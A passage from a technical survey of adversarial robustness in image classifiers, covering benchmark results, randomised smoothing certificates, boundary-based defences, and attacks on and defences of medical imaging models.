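½(1 + tanh(5(1 − κ/5))).

An image that the network already gets wrong (κ = 0) has a weight of almost 1. An image that becomes misclassified after five steps has a weight of 0.5, and one that is still classified correctly after all ten has a weight of almost 0. However, as the one-pixel example showed, the number of steps doesn't measure an image's distance from the boundary.

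GAIRAT, which gives images near the boundary more weight in training, did very well against ordinary PGD. Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues (2021) then multiplied the logits by a positive constant before computing the attack's gradient. This can't move the decision boundary, yet accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 44% on a network trained only on CIFAR-10. They concluded that the uneven weights had made the network vulnerable to attacks that rescale its logits. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from gradient masking rather than a more distant boundary. Giving near images more weight could still work, but this result removes the best evidence for GAIRAT's version of the idea.

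### The best results so far

RobustBench lists 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255 and 30 ImageNet networks at 4/255, none newer than 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared them with ordinary networks. The figures below are accuracies in per cent, and the attack used is AutoAttack.

| | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Most robust network, unaltered images | 93.6 | 78.8 |
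| Most robust network, under attack | 75.3 | 62.1 |
| Average of all listed networks, under attack | 53.4 | 46.7 |
| Best ordinary network, unaltered images | 99.5 | 91.0 |

These are the best results on RobustBench, though someone may have published better ones elsewhere. On both collections, an attacker can still flip about one in five of the images that the most robust network classifies correctly. That is a great improvement on the 44.0% of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, but an attacker who could choose from a few dozen images would almost certainly find one to flip.

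Both leading networks use MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the internal features of an already robust network. This can also mask gradients, so evaluators should try adaptive attacks as well as AutoAttack before relying on the last percentage point or two of robust accuracy.

Weaker tests still make these networks look more robust than they are. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one ImageNet network from RobustBench had 48.4% accuracy on 1,000 images under 100-step PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

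The loss in ordinary accuracy depends on which networks are compared. The most robust CIFAR-10 network scores 5.9 points below the best ordinary one, and the most robust ImageNet network scores about 12 points below. Some of that gap comes from the choice of network and training data. When Bunzel matched each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include many old and weak defences. However, some of the robust networks were trained on extra images that their ordinary counterparts were not trained on, which would make the loss look smaller. Mouton and colleagues found similar losses of 10 to 12 points on two medical collections.

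A network can also be robust in one norm and weak in another. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in three norms. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for four of the networks they tested.

| Network | Norm used in training | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | L-infinity | 67.8 | 70.9 | 10.3 |
| Rade and colleagues | L2 | 44.1 | 77.1 | 43.1 |
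| Jiang and colleagues | L1 | 35.5 | 62.2 | 52.0 |
| Maini and colleagues | all three | 35.5 | 58.9 | 41.3 |

An attacker who concentrated the change in fewer pixels would defeat the first network on nine images in ten, even though that network would look like the best choice on the L-infinity leaderboard. The network trained against all three norms has more even protection but doesn't have the best score in any column. The networks also differ in size and training data, so it is unclear from the table how much of this is due to the norms. Rankings also change with ε, even within one norm. *Auto-ART* cites a broader test by Dai and colleagues of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing.

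### Would more data and larger networks close the gap?

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fitted curves relating CIFAR-10 robustness to the size of the network, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic images. The curves showed that earlier work had used computing power inefficiently, and a better balance produced a network with about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, three percentage points above the previous best. If the curves hold, robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%.

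The researchers then showed people images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Some of the altered images no longer looked like their original class. In such small pictures, a change of eight grey levels per value can make one blurry animal look like another. The network's "mistake" on those images is arguably reasonable, as it was for the ambiguous curves in Kindermans and Staats's experiment.

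If the estimate is right, the gap worth closing on CIFAR-10 is from 75% to about 90%, not 100%. The estimate is rough because the human study was small and the curves extend well beyond any network trained so far. It also shouldn't be applied to ImageNet, where the images are larger and the usual budget is half as big.

Size alone explains little of the difference between ImageNet defences. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports that a vision transformer with 23 million weights scored 49.5% under AutoAttack, while two networks with about 104 million weights each scored 49.6%. Training method and network design also matter.

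*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) examined scaling up ordinary training. It found that a tenfold increase in training data lowered attack success by about 3% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by about 13%. But it used attacks such as random changes, masks and image corruptions, so an ordinary network could improve against all of them and still fail under a one-level gradient attack.

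### A guaranteed radius

All the robust accuracies above could fall if someone invents a better attack. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that no attack can break. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to build a new classifier from any existing one. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with the original, and returns the most common answer.

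Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the top class wins a share p₁ of the votes, and the runner-up gets p₂. The vote can't change within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1,

R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32.

The formula is easier to understand for a flat boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies land on the correct side, the image must be 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from the boundary, which is 1.28 × 0.25 = 0.32. Cohen and colleagues proved that a flat boundary is the worst case, so an image with the same vote shares is at least this far from the voting classifier's boundary, whatever the shape of the original classifier's boundary.

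The guarantee applies to the voting classifier, not the original one. It means only that the answer stays the same, so the method can certify a wrong answer.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because it has to estimate the unknown vote shares from samples and allow for sampling error. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% risk of a false certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, this procedure can guarantee a vote share of only about 99.993%, which limits R to 3.8σ, or 0.95 when σ is 0.25. If the vote is too close, the classifier has to abstain.

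More noise would allow a larger radius, but a σ of 0.25 already moves each pixel value by about 64 grey levels. The network has to train on images this noisy, so it loses fine detail. An ImageNet network built this way was provably right on 49% of images for any change within an L2 radius of 0.5.

That radius is smaller than it sounds. In a 224 × 224 colour image, a change of length 0.5 typically alters each value by a third of a grey level. The radius of 0.32 in the example covers every L-infinity change of up to 1.5 levels on a CIFAR-10 image, but only up to 0.2 levels on a 224 × 224 image. Covering the usual CIFAR-10 budget of eight levels would take an L2 radius of 1.74. Smoothing therefore gives much firmer evidence than an attack does, but only about much smaller changes than most L-infinity tests allow.

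### Using the attacker's nearness to the boundary

Minimum-norm attacks stop just past the boundary, and several defences try to exploit this. Cao and Gong (2017) proposed region-based classification, which samples random points in a small cube around the image and takes a majority vote of their predicted labels. It kept the network's ordinary accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and resisted existing attacks much better.

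Taking a vote over the points in a cube around an attacked image corrects the mistake only where the wrong region juts out towards the original image in a narrow bulge, so that most of the cube lies in the correct region. If the boundary between two classes were flat, at least half of any cube centred on the wrong side would also lie on the wrong side, and the vote would repeat the mistake however close the attacked image was to the boundary.

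He, Li and Song (2018) replied in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* with the OptMargin attack. It adds up the Carlini-Wagner loss at several points around the altered image and keeps searching until the network misclassifies all of them. This requires a larger perturbation, but it makes the majority vote give the wrong answer.

They also measured the distance to the boundary in many random directions, well beyond the small cube. At that range, the surroundings of OptMargin's images still differed from those of ordinary images, so a defender could tell the two apart. Detection therefore remained a possible defence, at least until someone designed an attack that imitated the wider surroundings too.

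Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, try to recover the original label instead. They assume a separate detector has already flagged the image. They then attack the image a second time, lowering the score of the class the network currently predicts, and accept the first new label that appears. DeepFool's result in the one-pixel example would be easy to undo this way because it is only just past the boundary.

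On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the method restored the correct label for more than 90% of adversarial examples from seven attacks designed to cause any misclassification. In a smaller comparison on CIFAR-10, JPEG compression recovered at most 40% of the labels, and a network trained to remove noise recovered 45% to 73%.

The defence worked less well when the attacker chose which wrong class the network would predict. The table gives the share of ImageNet labels restored by a second attack that follows a single gradient. Classes are ranked by the network's scores for the original image, so the second-ranked class is the closest rival.

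| First attack | Any wrong class | Second-ranked class | Fifth-ranked class | Mean L2 length, fifth-ranked class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 93% | 92% | 16% | 23.6 |
| Kurakin's repeated version | 99% | 100% | 89% | 0.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99% | 97% | 83% | 0.2 |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 73% | 52% | 53.4 |

The second attack works least well when the first one used a large perturbation. Across the three collections, it restored only 12% to 17% of labels after the fast gradient sign method had targeted the fifth-ranked class. Morimoto and colleagues suggest this may be because a third class lies between the wrong region and the original one, or because the gradient points elsewhere.

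The high success rates depend on attackers stopping soon after they cross the boundary. On CIFAR-10, the average Carlini-Wagner perturbation had an L2 length of 0.157, and a change of less than 0.003 was enough to undo it. An attacker who expected this defence could push the image further into the wrong region, as He and colleagues did. In the one-pixel example, if the attacker continued to 0.2, the slope there would be zero and the second attack would have no direction to follow.

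False alarms also cause errors, because the second attack continues until the label changes, so every correctly classified image that the detector flags by mistake ends up with a wrong label. If the detector flags 5% of unaltered images, the system's accuracy on unaltered images could fall by up to five percentage points.

### Defending medical classifiers

Oncology researchers tested adversarial training on CT images of lung nodules, mammograms of breast lesions and MRI images of brain lesions. They used the VGG16 network design for all three, and for CIFAR-10 as a comparison. Each medical task had two classes, cancer or no cancer. The table gives accuracies in per cent and gains in percentage points.

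| | CT | Mammography | MRI | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 75.4 | 76.4 | 93.6 | 86.1 |
| PGD with a budget of 0.004 | 25.6 | 23.9 | 6.4 | 71.9 |
| Largest fall under any attack tested | 49.8 | 52.9 | 87.3 | 77.3 |
| Largest gain on altered images from adversarial training | 42.9 | 35.7 | 73.2 | – |

The medical figures in the second row probably don't show partial robustness. In each case, accuracy under attack is within about a point of 100% minus the original accuracy. This would happen if the attack reversed nearly every prediction, making the wrong ones right. An attack can do this in a two-class task if it uses the network's own prediction instead of the true label. By the usual definition, robust accuracy would then be close to zero.

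The comparison with CIFAR-10 is fairer than Ma and colleagues' because it used the same network and attacks on both datasets, and it supports their claim that medical classifiers are more fragile. It doesn't isolate the cause, though, because CIFAR-10 images are tiny and larger images can be attacked with smaller changes to each pixel. A budget of 0.004 is one grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but the researchers rescaled the medical images to unit variance. If they applied the budget after rescaling, it was less than half a level.

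Adversarial training helped on all three kinds of scan, but it helped less as the perturbations grew. The network gained little robustness if the perturbation budget used in training was too small, and failed to learn the task at all if it was too large. Hirano and colleagues had seen little benefit from adversarial training on skin, retinal and chest images, so its success seems to depend heavily on how developers apply it.

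The oncology researchers also estimated how large a perturbation each image needed before the prediction changed, and set aside the most sensitive fifth. Accuracy on the remaining unaltered images was 5.9 points higher for CT, 3.7 for mammography and 5.2 for MRI. This means that the most sensitive fifth contained about 85% of the network's ordinary mistakes for MRI, about 39% for CT and about 33% for mammography. A hospital could send the most sensitive scans to a radiologist. This would catch ordinary errors rather than attacks, so it would be useful even if nobody attacked the system.

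Detection is the main alternative to retraining. Ma and colleagues trained simple detectors on the network's internal features, and these separated altered medical images from unaltered ones with an AUC above 98%. A perturbation too small to see in the image can therefore greatly change the network's internal features.

In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) tested five detectors on the same three kinds of cancer image. They trained the detectors on images altered by Kurakin's repeated attack. The table shows how accurately three of the detectors distinguished unaltered images from images altered by PGD with a budget of 0.004.

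| Detector | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 80.5% |
| Random forest on DenseNet features | 90.6% | 67.1% | 86.9% |

Even a detector that is 90% accurate would be hard to use in a hospital, where altered scans are presumably rare. If one scan in 10,000 were altered and the detector misclassified about 10% of both altered and unaltered scans, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every altered scan.

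Joel and colleagues also used a mixture of unaltered and altered images to compare detection with adversarial training. The undefended classifiers scored about 50% on this mixture.

| Defence | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |
| Detection | 75.6% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 80.0% |

The rows measure slightly different things. An adversarially trained network has to classify the altered images correctly, whereas a detector excludes them from the score by rejecting them. With a perfect detector, the score equals the classifier's ordinary accuracy, and the CT and mammography figures match this almost exactly. Rejection may be enough if someone can repeat the scan or read it by eye, but it doesn't provide a diagnosis.

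Smaller perturbations were harder to detect. Training the detector on smaller perturbations helped up to a point, after which the perturbed and original images became too similar for it to learn the difference. Joel and colleagues find this less concerning because weak attacks also do less damage to the classifier. That was true of their networks, but Ma and colleagues' chest X-ray classifiers failed at a perturbation of 0.3/255, so a developer would need to check that the detector starts working at a smaller perturbation than the attack does. The test also did not include attackers who try to evade the detector. Detectors have generally done badly against attackers who know about them and compute a perturbation that fools both the detector and the classifier.
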